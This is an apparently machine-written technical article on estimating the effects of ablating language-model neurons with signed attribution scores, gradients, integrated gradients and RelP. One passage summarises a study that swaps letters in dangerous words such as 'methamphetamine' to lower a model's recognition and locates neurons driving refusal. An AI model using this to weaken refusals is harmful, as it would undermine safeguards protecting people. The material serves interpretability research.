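# Predicting what ablating neurons does to a language model's output from signed attribution scores

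## Background: neurons, ablation and first-order estimates

Ablating a neuron in a language model means overwriting its value, usually with zero, and running the model again to measure how the output changes. Researchers use ablation to find the parts of a model that cause a behavior, such as recalling a fact or making a verb agree with its subject. Ablation can also help them find a way to fix unwanted behavior. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), an edit to two neurons left none of 128 test runs looping. A signed attribution score estimates the effect of an ablation without running the ablated model. It combines the neuron's original value with the sensitivity of the output to that value. The sum of several neurons' scores predicts the effect of ablating them together.

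Researchers estimate the effects of ablations because measuring each one exactly takes a lot of computation. Every exact ablation requires a forward pass, one complete run of the model from prompt to output. GPT-2 XL, an early model that Nanda uses as an example in *Attribution Patching*, has 307,200 neurons, so testing each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 31 million forward passes. For Chinchilla 70B, a larger model, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing groups of neurons would take even more passes, since 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. A backward pass, the calculation that also supplies the derivatives for training, gives the sensitivity of the output to every activation at once, and Nanda estimates that it takes about as much computation as two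 forward passes.

Most neurons contribute little to any one behavior. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) analyzes negation across 353,280 neurons. The top 1% hold 39.7% of the positive attribution score, and the top 10% hold 75.5%. Ranking neurons by score therefore narrows the search a great deal, though the other 90% still hold about a quarter of the positive total.

### From a neuron to the model's answer

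A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a vector, a list of numbers, that the model updates layer by layer. This vector is called the residual stream, an idea that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a running sum. The sum starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

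An MLP first multiplies its input by one or more matrices and applies a nonlinear function to the result. It then multiplies the new vector by an output matrix, the down-projection, to get back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that enters the output matrix. Its activation, a, is the number it holds at one token position on one prompt. The layers of Gemma-2-9B that Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied have up to 14,336 neurons each. Written out for n neurons, the output of the layer is

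a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where w₁ is the first row of the output matrix, w₂ the second, and so on. Setting one activation to zero deletes one term of this sum, as the formulas in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) show, and leaves the layer's other terms alone. Later layers do change, because they compute their own contributions from a residual stream that now lacks the deleted term.

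Some earlier studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their units instead. Arora and colleagues compared the two choices on subject-verb agreement and found that circuits (small sets of components that account for a behavior) were about 100 times smaller when made of activations. They hypothesize that activations are more likely than output coordinates to line up individually with concepts, because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately.

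ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron that uses it never has a negative activation. In the gated MLPs of Llama, OLMo and Gemma, activations can have either sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the SwiGLU variant, in which each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, x_gate and x_in, and its activation is Swish(x_gate) · x_in. Swish is a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises with positive ones, but x_in can be positive or negative. If x_gate = 2 and x_in = −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, and the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output row to the residual stream. Whether removing a gated neuron raises or lowers the output therefore depends as much on the sign of its activation on the prompt as on its weights.

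After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a final matrix to get the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability of coming next. Greedy decoding generates text by picking the token with the highest logit at each step.

An attribution score makes predictions about a single number, the output measure F, which is commonly the difference between two logits. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", and F was the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". Yavuz then overwrote 12 neurons with their activations from a prompt that asked only who the main character is. F fell below zero, and greedy decoding produced "Simba". If F had fallen but remained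 above zero, the text would have stayed the same, even though overwriting the neurons would still have had a measurable effect.

### Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching

Ablation replaces an activation with a chosen value, such as zero or an average, and lets the rest of the model recompute. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 0.5% of neurons in Qwen3-8B with the highest scores for a set of school math problems. Accuracy on such problems fell from 80.1% to 0.8%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.9%.

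An ablation also has to specify token positions. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, whereas *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* ablates neurons at every position except the first. These are different experiments even when the neuron is the same, so a prediction has to include exactly the positions that are ablated.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect exactly. Nanda's example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". To test whether an activation carries information about who is giving, researchers copy it from the first run into the second and measure how much the logit difference between the names changes. The comparison doesn't measure what the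 two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, list causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for the technique and cite Vig and colleagues (2020) for it. Kramár and colleagues treat zero ablation as the special case in which the new value is zero.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching without changing any activations. It multiplies the planned change in an activation by the gradient of F with respect to that activation, computed on the run to be patched. Estimating the effects for all neurons takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Zero ablation does not need the second prompt, because the planned change is the negative of the activation.

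### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line. With the prompt and everything else fixed, F is a function of one neuron's activation. Suppose that activation is 2 on the untouched run. The gradient is the slope of F at 2, and if the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero, F would drop by 2 times the gradient. This is the predicted drop, while the measured drop is F(2) − F(0). The table gives both for four invented functions, each of which equals 5 when the activation is zero.

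| F as a function of a | Gradient at a = 2 | Predicted drop | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3a | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 + 3a − 0.5a² | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 + 3a − a² | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 + 4 tanh(a) | 0.28 | 0.57 | 3.86 |

The estimate is exact for the straight line. The function 5 + 3a − 0.5a² flattens as the activation grows, so its slope at 2 is smaller than its average slope between 0 and 2, and the estimate is half the true effect. For 5 + 3a − a², the estimate has the wrong sign. This function peaks at 1.5 and is falling at 2, so the estimated change in F is positive, but removing the neuron lowers F. The tanh curve is almost flat at 2, which researchers call saturation, so the estimate misses most of a large effect.

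For a smooth F the gap has a definite form:

measured drop = a · F′(a) − ½ a² · F″(a) + remainder

Here F′ is the gradient and F″ the second derivative. The first term is the prediction, and the second is the curvature term, which a linear prediction omits. For 5 + 3a − 0.5a² the second derivative is −1, so the curvature term is +2, exactly the missing amount. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the same decomposition for patching in general. The curvature term grows with the square of the change in activation, and if the curvature does not vary too fast, the remainder grows at most with the cube. So for the same neuron, an estimate can be very good for a small change and poor for a large one.

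The neuron's own nonlinear function adds nothing to this error, because the activation is that function's output and the output matrix is linear. The curvature comes from later attention blocks, normalization steps and MLP nonlinearities. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error of attribution patching to this downstream response. Kramár and colleagues describe a typical case in attention, where a weight already close to its maximum barely changes under a small perturbation but can collapse under a full replacement.

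Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of the network, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for an entire residual stream. Single neurons are smaller still, so the approximation may also work for them. It is less likely to work for a neuron with an unusually large activation, or for hundreds of neurons removed together.

### The sign of a drop

Throughout what follows, the measured drop is

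drop = F(untouched run) − F(ablated run)

and a signed score estimates this quantity. A positive score means that removing the neuron lowers F, and a negative score means that removal raises it. If F is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", and an ablation takes it from 4 to 1, the drop is 3 and the neuron was supporting "Scar". Yavuz uses this convention, and so do Onami and colleagues, whose score estimates the fall in the probability of the correct answer.

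Other papers report the change with the opposite sign. Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Zhang and colleagues subtract the untouched run from the altered one, so a neuron that supports the answer gets a negative number. Likewise, in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a positive score means that removing the neuron would raise the probability of the looping token. These values need their signs flipped before they can be compared with drops.

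Absolute values are a worse problem. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, which suits their goal of finding important components. Such scores can rank neurons, but their sum does not predict the drop in F, because neurons that support the answer no longer cancel against neurons that oppose it. When a paper's convention is unclear, ablating a few neurons with large scores and checking whether F rises or falls will usually reveal it.

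### A short history

Taylor estimates of this kind are older than their use on language models, and Kramár and colleagues credit Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). Scores for the importance of internal neurons followed in 2018, among them the conductance of Dhamdhere and colleagues, which averages gradients along a path of inputs. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits by resetting them to reference values, then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Gradient times change in activation did about as well as the slower path method, but they advised against using the gradient method in most cases because of saturation. Nanda introduced attribution patching for language models in 2023, and Syed,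 Rager and Conmy found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that it beat the existing automated methods for locating circuits. Work on single neurons increased in 2025 and 2026. Jafari and colleagues (2025) proposed a modified gradient, RelP, which Arora and colleagues applied to individual neurons, finding that about 100 of them are enough to control subject-verb agreement. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. He said that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda doubted that such interpretations could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. That same month Zhang and colleagues published corrections for attribution patching, which they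 tested on the neurons of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in November Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of 12-neuron groups in four small models.

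## Computing signed scores and adding them into a predicted drop

A signed score needs an estimate of how much F changes per unit of a neuron's activation. The estimate can come from the model's weights alone, which gives a direct score, or from a backward pass, which gives a gradient score.

### Direct scores

Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector in the model's final matrix. The token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream (a dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results). Suppose again that F is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". Subtracting the unembedding vector of "Simba" from that of "Scar" gives a vector d, and

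F = d · h

where h is the final residual stream at the last token. F can also compare two sets of tokens. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, wanted to know whether a model was about to refuse a harmful request. They averaged the logits of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the average for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". In that case d is the difference between the mean unembedding vectors of the two sets.

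Since h is a running sum, the dot product splits into one piece for each thing the model added to it:

F = d · embedding + d · attention outputs + a₁(d · w₁) + a₂(d · w₂) + …

There is one term for every neuron in every layer, and the factor d · w is that neuron's direct weight, c. Common software stores the output matrix transposed, so in code the neuron's output row is a column and the formula reads c = d · W_down[:,n]. Zeroing a set of neurons S deletes their terms, which gives

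predicted drop = sum of c · a over the neurons in S

The formula still lacks the rescaling step before the final matrix. In most recent models, this step divides h by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. To include it, we multiply d by those factors and divide by the root-mean-square size of h on the untouched run. Without this correction, the scores are in the wrong units, and leaving out the learned factors can also put them in the wrong order. Even with the correction, a small error remains when the ablation changes the size of h.

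*ACE* (2025), which presents a method for editing the facts a model recalls, derives the same sum and calls each neuron's contribution "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". That is true of the arithmetic within one run. It is not true of an ablation, because later layers recompute their outputs. Writing a′ for an activation in the ablated run, and leaving the rescaling aside, the full account is

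measured drop = sum of c · a over S + sum of c · (a − a′) over all other neurons + d · (change in attention outputs)

where the last change is also the untouched value minus the ablated one. The direct prediction keeps only the first sum. For neurons in the last layer the other two are zero, since nothing comes after them except the rescaling. For a neuron in an early layer they can be most of the effect. It is therefore no surprise that the 50 neurons Liu and colleagues selected in Qwen3-4B all lie in the last fifth of the network.

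Earlier work on GPT-2 also used direct scores. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how the model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start. For each of the 3,072 neurons in one layer, it multiplies the neuron's output row by the unembedding weights and by the neuron's activation to show which years the neuron raises or lowers. No single neuron favored all the later years and only those, but the sum of the ten most important neurons partly reproduced the pattern of the whole layer.

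Direct scores take little compute. The weights c depend only on the model and on F, so they need to be computed only once, and the activations take one forward pass per prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the method therefore works on models compressed to four-bit numbers, and they estimate that gradient methods use about three times as much memory.

### Gradient scores

The gradient ∂F/∂a covers every route from the neuron to the output. By the chain rule, it equals w · g, where w is the neuron's output row and g is the gradient of F with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. The direct weight is w · d, and the difference between g and d comes from later layers that respond to the neuron's output. If a neuron's direct weight is 0.2 and later layers add another 0.5 to F for each unit of its activation, the gradient is 0.7. With an activation of 2, the direct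 score is 0.4 and the gradient score is 1.4.

For any replacement value r, the score is the attribution patching estimate with its sign reversed, so that it predicts a drop:

(a − r) · ∂F/∂a

and the predicted drop is the sum of these scores over every neuron and position in the ablated set. To compute them, a researcher runs the prompt, stores the vector that enters each output matrix, calculates F and runs one backward pass. The rest is multiplication and addition.

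The two forms differ most at token positions before the last one. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". "Keys" determines the verb, but the model computes the logits at "cabinet". A neuron at "keys" has a direct score of exactly zero, because the residual stream at that position can affect the logits only through attention. Yet neurons at the subject were essential to the mechanism, and using a gradient that passes through attention identifies them.

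Yao and colleagues took about 40 seconds on one GPU to score all the MLP neurons of Pythia-1B at one position on 400 examples. Measuring the real effect of intervening on a chosen set took one or two seconds. So for a few sets, it is faster to run the ablations than to predict their effects. Scores save time when there are many possible sets, or when we don't yet know which neurons to ablate.

Gradient scores have a drawback when the set spans several layers. Suppose that neuron U in layer 5 has a direct weight of zero and affects F only through neuron V in layer 10, whose activation is always three times U's. U's activation is 2, V's is 6, and V's direct weight is 0.5.

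| Neurons set to zero | Measured drop | Sum of direct scores | Sum of gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| V | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| U and V | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The gradient scores correctly predict the effect of ablating each neuron alone, but adding them counts the same effect twice when both are ablated. The direct scores add up to the right drop for the pair but miss U's effect when only U is ablated. Because this example is linear, a better estimate of the slope would not fix either error. Nanda notes the same limit for attribution patching, where scores add up within a layer but not across layers.

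As a compromise, Yao and colleagues let the gradient flow through the residual stream and attention but blocked it at all other MLPs. In the example, this would give U a score of zero. They acknowledge that blocking undervalues neurons that work through later MLPs, whereas with an unblocked gradient both the earlier and the later neuron can get credit. The blocked and unblocked versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The choice therefore matters a lot for a sum over a thousand neurons, though it hardly affects which neurons rank highest.

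### Ranking neurons and predicting an ablation

Many papers select neurons with a score that compares two prompts. Liu and colleagues swapped neighboring letters in dangerous words, turning "methamphetamine" into "metahmphetamine". A person can still read the word, but the model receives different tokens and is less likely to recognize it. Their contrast score multiplies a neuron's direct weight by the change in its activation between the two versions, so a neuron ranks high only if it responds to the swap and also affects F. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient instead of the direct weight and compares prompts such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, whose correct answers differ.

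Zero ablation removes a neuron's whole activation, including the part that is the same on both prompts. A contrast score leaves that part out, so it can be far from the predicted drop. The table shows three invented neurons, each with a direct weight of 0.5. The neurons are ablated on the first prompt, and the contrast score uses the activation on the first prompt minus the activation on the second.

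| Neuron | a on the first prompt | a on the second prompt | Contrast score | Predicted drop, c · a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | −1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | −1.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Neuron A barely changes between the two prompts and would rank last, but zeroing it should lower F more than zeroing either of the others. For neuron C, the contrast gives the wrong sign for the effect of ablation. Its activation lowers F on both prompts, though less on the first, so zeroing it should raise F.

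The contrast score is still a sensible prediction of the effect of activation patching. If the replacement value r is the activation from the second prompt, then a − r is exactly the change between the prompts. A prediction should use the distance that the intervention will actually move the activation. Liu and colleagues follow this rule. They choose neurons by contrast score, then predict the effect of zero ablation by adding c · a over the chosen neurons. For 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, this prediction came within 4% of the measured change.

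Han and colleagues used their scores only to select neurons. For each of 46 tasks, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative prompt, which is the intervention whose effect their score estimates. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain, such as physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Zero ablation gave similar results. This is good evidence that a contrast score can find neurons that matter under zero ablation, but it does not test whether the scores have the right size.

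Yao and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on their verbs, using the modified gradient RelP. One multiplies the gradient by the neuron's activation, with zero as the baseline. The other multiplies the same gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentences. The two scores ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

The mix of singular and plural subjects in the data probably explains much of this agreement. F is always the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, so a neuron's gradient tends to change sign when the subject changes from plural to singular. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a plural sentence, where its gradient is 0.3, and 4 on the singular version, where its gradient is −0.3. Its zero-baseline scores are 1.5 and −1.2, which average 0.15, while its activation-difference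 scores are both 0.3. Averaging the zero-baseline scores cancels the activation that the two sentences share, leaving half the average activation-difference score. If that holds for every neuron, both methods produce the same ranking, even though their average scores differ by a factor of two. This cancellation doesn't occur on a single prompt or a set of prompts that all call for the same answer, so the scores can disagree as they do for neuron A.

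### Keeping the signs

The next example has four neurons to remove from one layer.

| Neuron | Activation a | Direct weight c | Contribution c · a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The predicted drop in F from zeroing neurons 1 and 2 is 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. For all four neurons it is 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.6, which is lower because zeroing neuron 3 is predicted to raise F by 0.4. Adding absolute values would give 3.4 for the four neurons, which is 31% too high. This error grows with the number of opposing neurons in the set. If positive and negative scores are about equally common and equally large, the signed sum can be close to zero, while the sum of absolute values rises with every neuron added.

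Cancellation also affects the choice of neurons. Liu and colleagues tried ranking neurons by the size of their change in activation, ignoring c, and found that ablating the top 50 did less than ablating the top 10. They attributed this to neurons of opposite sign among the extra 40, and ranked by the absolute value of the contrast score instead. That removes neurons with little effect on F, but does not by itself exclude neurons that lower F. For the largest possible drop from zero ablation, the neurons to choose are those with the most positive signed c · a.

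Neuron 2 raises F even though its direct weight is negative, because its activation is negative too. In gated MLPs, the sign of c alone doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers F. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* notes that reversing the signs of both a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights leaves its behavior unchanged. This reversal flips the signs of c and a but preserves their product. Liu and colleagues divide their 50 neurons into 22 with positive c, which they describe as promoting refusal, and 28 with negative c, which they describe as suppressing compliance. Qwen3-4B has gated MLPs, so classifying its neurons this way also requires knowing the signs of their activations. A neuron with negative c pushes toward refusal only on prompts where its activation is negative.

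Averaging over prompts can also lose the sign. The algorithm in *Perturbation Probing* combines a neuron's contrast scores by taking their root mean square (the square root of the average squared score). The result is called signed importance in the paper, but it is never negative. If a neuron contributes 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its root mean square is 1 and its ordinary mean is 0. The root mean square is useful for finding a neuron that matters on many prompts in different directions. Onami and colleagues use the ordinary mean, which is the correct way to predict the average drop over a set of prompts. A prediction for one particular prompt has to use that prompt's own scores.

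### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient at the original activation may be a poor guide to what happens on the way to zero, as the table of invented functions in the background section showed. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient at several points between the replacement value and the original activation, then multiplying by the distance:

score = (a − r) · average of ∂F/∂a between r and a

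For the function 5 + 4 tanh(a) at a = 2, the ordinary gradient score was 0.57 and the measured drop was 3.86. The gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the midpoints of four equal steps from 0 to 2, average 1.93. Multiplying that average by the activation, 2, gives 3.86. Arora and colleagues' formula uses the end of each step instead of the middle, and with ten steps it would give 3.48 here.

When one neuron moves toward its replacement value and the rest of the model recomputes, the neuron's score converges to the measured drop as the number of points grows. But scoring neurons one at a time this way is not useful, because actually ablating a neuron takes only one forward pass. Moving all of a layer's activations toward their replacement values together scores the whole layer in a few passes. The scores then add up to the drop from replacing the entire layer, but a single neuron's score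 may no longer match the drop from removing that neuron alone.

If F = a₁ · a₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, zeroing either neuron or both lowers F from 6 to 0. Each neuron's gradient score is 6, which correctly predicts the drop from zeroing that neuron alone, but the two scores add up to 12, twice the drop from zeroing both. Integrated gradients gives each neuron a score of 3, so the sum is correct for the pair, but each score is half the effect of zeroing one neuron. The better method therefore depends on whether the ablation removes one neuron or the whole group whose activations were varied along the integration path.

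Conductance uses a path of inputs instead of a path of activations. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from an uninformative input, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros, and blend it gradually into the real one. At each step they multiply the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation, then add up the products. In one of their examples, the output stops rising once a neuron's activation reaches 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient score is zero but the conductance is 1.

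A common shortcut is to average the gradient over the path of inputs and multiply that average by the total change in activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this shortcut for connections between components. The result equals conductance if the activation changes at a steady rate, but can differ otherwise. For example, suppose the activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 2 during the second, where the gradient is 3. The conductance is 0 · 1 + 2 · 3 = 6, while the shortcut multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 2 and gives 4.

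Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the conductances of one hidden layer add up to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. The proof assumes that all information from the input passes through that layer. In a language model, the residual stream carries information around each MLP, so the neurons of a single MLP account for only part of the difference. Conductance also differs from zero ablation because it leaves out any activation the neuron already had on the baseline input. This may partly explain why, in their image classifier, activation times gradient correlated more strongly with the effects of ablating filters one at a time (0.92) than conductance did (0.79). Their own explanation is that ablating one filter is much like computing a gradient. Onami and colleagues present activation times gradient as a low-compute approximation to this family of path methods.

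### Relevance patching

Path methods need a backward pass for every point on the path, and Arora and colleagues used ten points. Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The model runs forward as usual, and the backward pass then treats some of its nonlinear parts as constants. It fixes the normalization divisor at its value on the prompt. It also fixes the attention weights, so only the content that attention copies can vary. The function Swish(x) equals x times a factor between 0 and 1, and the backward pass fixes that factor too.

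The product inside a gated neuron needs a further rule because both of its factors depend on the residual stream. If the factors are 2x and 3x, and x = 1, the output is 6x² = 6 but its gradient is 12x = 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient credits x with twice the output. Credit would double this way each time it passed back through a gated MLP, so RelP halves the gradient at the product. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the scores of a gated MLP's inputs add up to its output.

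Holding the Swish factor fixed replaces the tangent at x with a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. At x = 3, the tangent has a slope of 1.09 and the line from the origin has a slope of 0.95. If an ablation lowers the input from 3 to 0, Swish falls by 2.86, which the line from the origin predicts exactly, while the tangent predicts 3.26. If the ablation lowers the input only to 2, Swish falls by 1.10, and the tangent's prediction of 1.09 is closer than the line's 0.95. RelP's coefficients are therefore not always more accurate than gradients, though Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that they tracked activation patching much more closely for whole MLP outputs. The coefficients also miss any effect that removing a neuron has on which tokens a later attention head draws on, because RelP holds the attention weights fixed.

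Yao and colleagues ran both integrated gradients and RelP on their verbs. Integrated gradients took about three times as long, and 44 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both methods.

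## Choosing the output measure and the replacement value

The same ablation can change one output measure a lot and barely change another. A linear prediction can be exact for the difference between two logits but miss most of the effect on a probability. The ablation's effect also depends on the value that replaces the activation, because zeroing a neuron and setting it to its average usually change the activation by different amounts.

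### Output measures and how linear they are

The simplest output measure is a linear projection, F = d · h, which measures how far the final hidden state h points in a chosen direction d. It is taken before the model rescales h, so later layers are the only source of error. The direction usually compares two answers, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also suggest projecting onto a probe, a direction trained to detect some property of the text.

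A logit difference is the same kind of projection after the final normalization, so it measures how much more probable the model makes one token than another. Suppose an ablation lowers the projection from 4 to 3, in units of the original divisor, and also shrinks h, and with it the divisor, by 5%. The new logit difference is 3/0.95 = 3.16, so the measured drop is 0.84 instead of 1. The divisor is always positive, so it can change the size of a logit difference but not which token has the higher logit.

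Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, doesn't affect a logit difference, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit, and that number cancels when we compare two tokens. Anything else that raises both tokens' logits equally cancels too. In the sentence about John and Mary, a neuron that only signals that a name comes next gets a score near zero. But an ablation that damages the model broadly tends to pull all logits together, which shrinks the logit difference even if the neuron had nothing to do with the choice between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two tokens separately.

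A single logit is about as linear as a logit difference, but its zero point is arbitrary. A neuron that adds 1 to every logit would get a positive attribution score for the answer, even though it doesn't change the output probabilities. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from the answer's logit removes this problem.

The log-probability of a token measures how likely the model is to produce it in competition with the whole vocabulary. Its gradient has a simple form:

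gradient of log p = (1 − p) · gradient of (the token's logit − the weighted average of the other logits)

A token's log-probability behaves like the margin between its logit and the other tokens' logits, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The other logits are averaged using their tokens' probabilities as weights, so the likeliest competitors count most. When p is close to 1, the factor 1 − p is close to zero, and so is every attribution score. If the output measure is the probability instead, the factor is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

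### An example with two tokens

Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, and ignore normalization. The chosen token's logit exceeds the other's by a margin of 4. A neuron in the last layer contributes 5 to that margin, so zeroing the neuron leaves a margin of −1. The probability of the chosen token is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Output measure | Untouched run | Ablated run | Predicted drop | Measured drop |
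|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Log-probability | −0.018 | −1.313 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.269 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Divergence from the untouched run | 0 | 1.21 | 0 | −1.21 |

The prediction for the margin is exact. For the log-probability, the gradient is only 1 − 0.982 = 0.018 per unit of margin, so the predicted drop is 5 · 0.018 = 0.09. The true drop is 14 times larger, because the slope becomes much steeper as the margin falls, reaching 0.73 at −1. Adding the curvature term raises the prediction only to 0.31. If the margin had started at −4 instead, the predicted drop in log-probability would be 4.91 and the measured drop 4.98. Log-probability is therefore a good output measure when the model assigns the token a low probability, but a poor one when that probability is already high.

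With two tokens, the factor 1 − p is the same for every neuron on a given prompt, so it does not change how neurons rank on that prompt. However, it distorts averages over prompts. A neuron that adds 5 to the margin scores 0.09 on a prompt where p is about 0.98 and 2.5 on one where p is 0.5, so prompts with lower p dominate the average.

To predict a log-probability or a probability without this error, we can first predict the margin and then convert it. Here the predicted margin is 4 − 5 = −1, which converts to a log-probability of −1.31. With a full vocabulary, this requires a predicted logit for every token that has a real chance of coming next. Each additional logit takes only another dot product with direct scores, but a separate backward pass with gradient scores.

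Published error figures also depend on the output measure. Zhang and Wang used the log-probability of the correct token, so softmax may have caused part of the curvature they measured. Zhang and colleagues switched to a logit difference in their later paper, so error rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

The choice of output measure can affect which components look important. Zhang and Nanda tested several measures with activation patching on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Two of the model's attention heads are known to make the correct name less likely. When the altered prompt swapped one name for the other, the logit difference detected both heads, but probability detected only one. The correct name was probably already unlikely in the altered run, which left little room for its probability to fall. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference,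 and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree.

Accuracy has no useful gradient. It stays constant until the model's answer changes and then jumps, so a first-order prediction of its change is zero for every neuron. Accuracy is still sensible to measure after an ablation, especially of a whole group of neurons.

### Why a divergence gives no first-order prediction

A divergence measures how much the ablation changed the model's whole output distribution, so you don't have to choose two tokens in advance. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the vocabulary, weighted by p, where p is a token's probability in the unablated run and q is its probability in the ablated run.

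The KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the ablated model's is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so its gradient is zero at the unablated run. Attribution scores that multiply activations by this gradient are therefore also zero, however much the neurons matter. For this reason, Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures such as the logit difference, although earlier work on finding circuits had recommended KL divergence.

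A divergence also has no sign, so it can't distinguish neurons that support the answer from neurons that oppose it. Removing either kind increases the divergence. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If removing each of two neurons shifts the margin by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both therefore causes about four times the divergence of removing one. If the shifts are in opposite directions, the divergence from removing both is close to zero.

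The gradient of the divergence is zero only when the reference distribution comes from the same run that the researcher alters. Zhang and Nanda patched activations into the run on the altered prompt and measured the divergence from the run on the original prompt. The two distributions differ before any patching, so the gradient of that divergence is generally not zero.

Another solution is to average gradients along the path to the replacement value. In the two-token example, averaging the gradients at the midpoints of four equal steps gives a predicted divergence of 1.19, close to the true 1.21. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) combines this method, called integrated gradients, with a KL measure. It compares a model with a trained add-on, called an adapter, to the same model with the adapter's contributions scaled down. The main analysis uses seven steps and estimates a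 difference of 0.26 between two measures of how similar attribution scores are. The estimate was 0.31 with four steps and 0.06 with one step, and the one-step confidence interval included zero.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The three most common ablations differ only in the replacement value r, and so in the distance a − r that multiplies the gradient.

| Ablation | Replacement value | First-order score | What it removes |
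|---|---|---|---|
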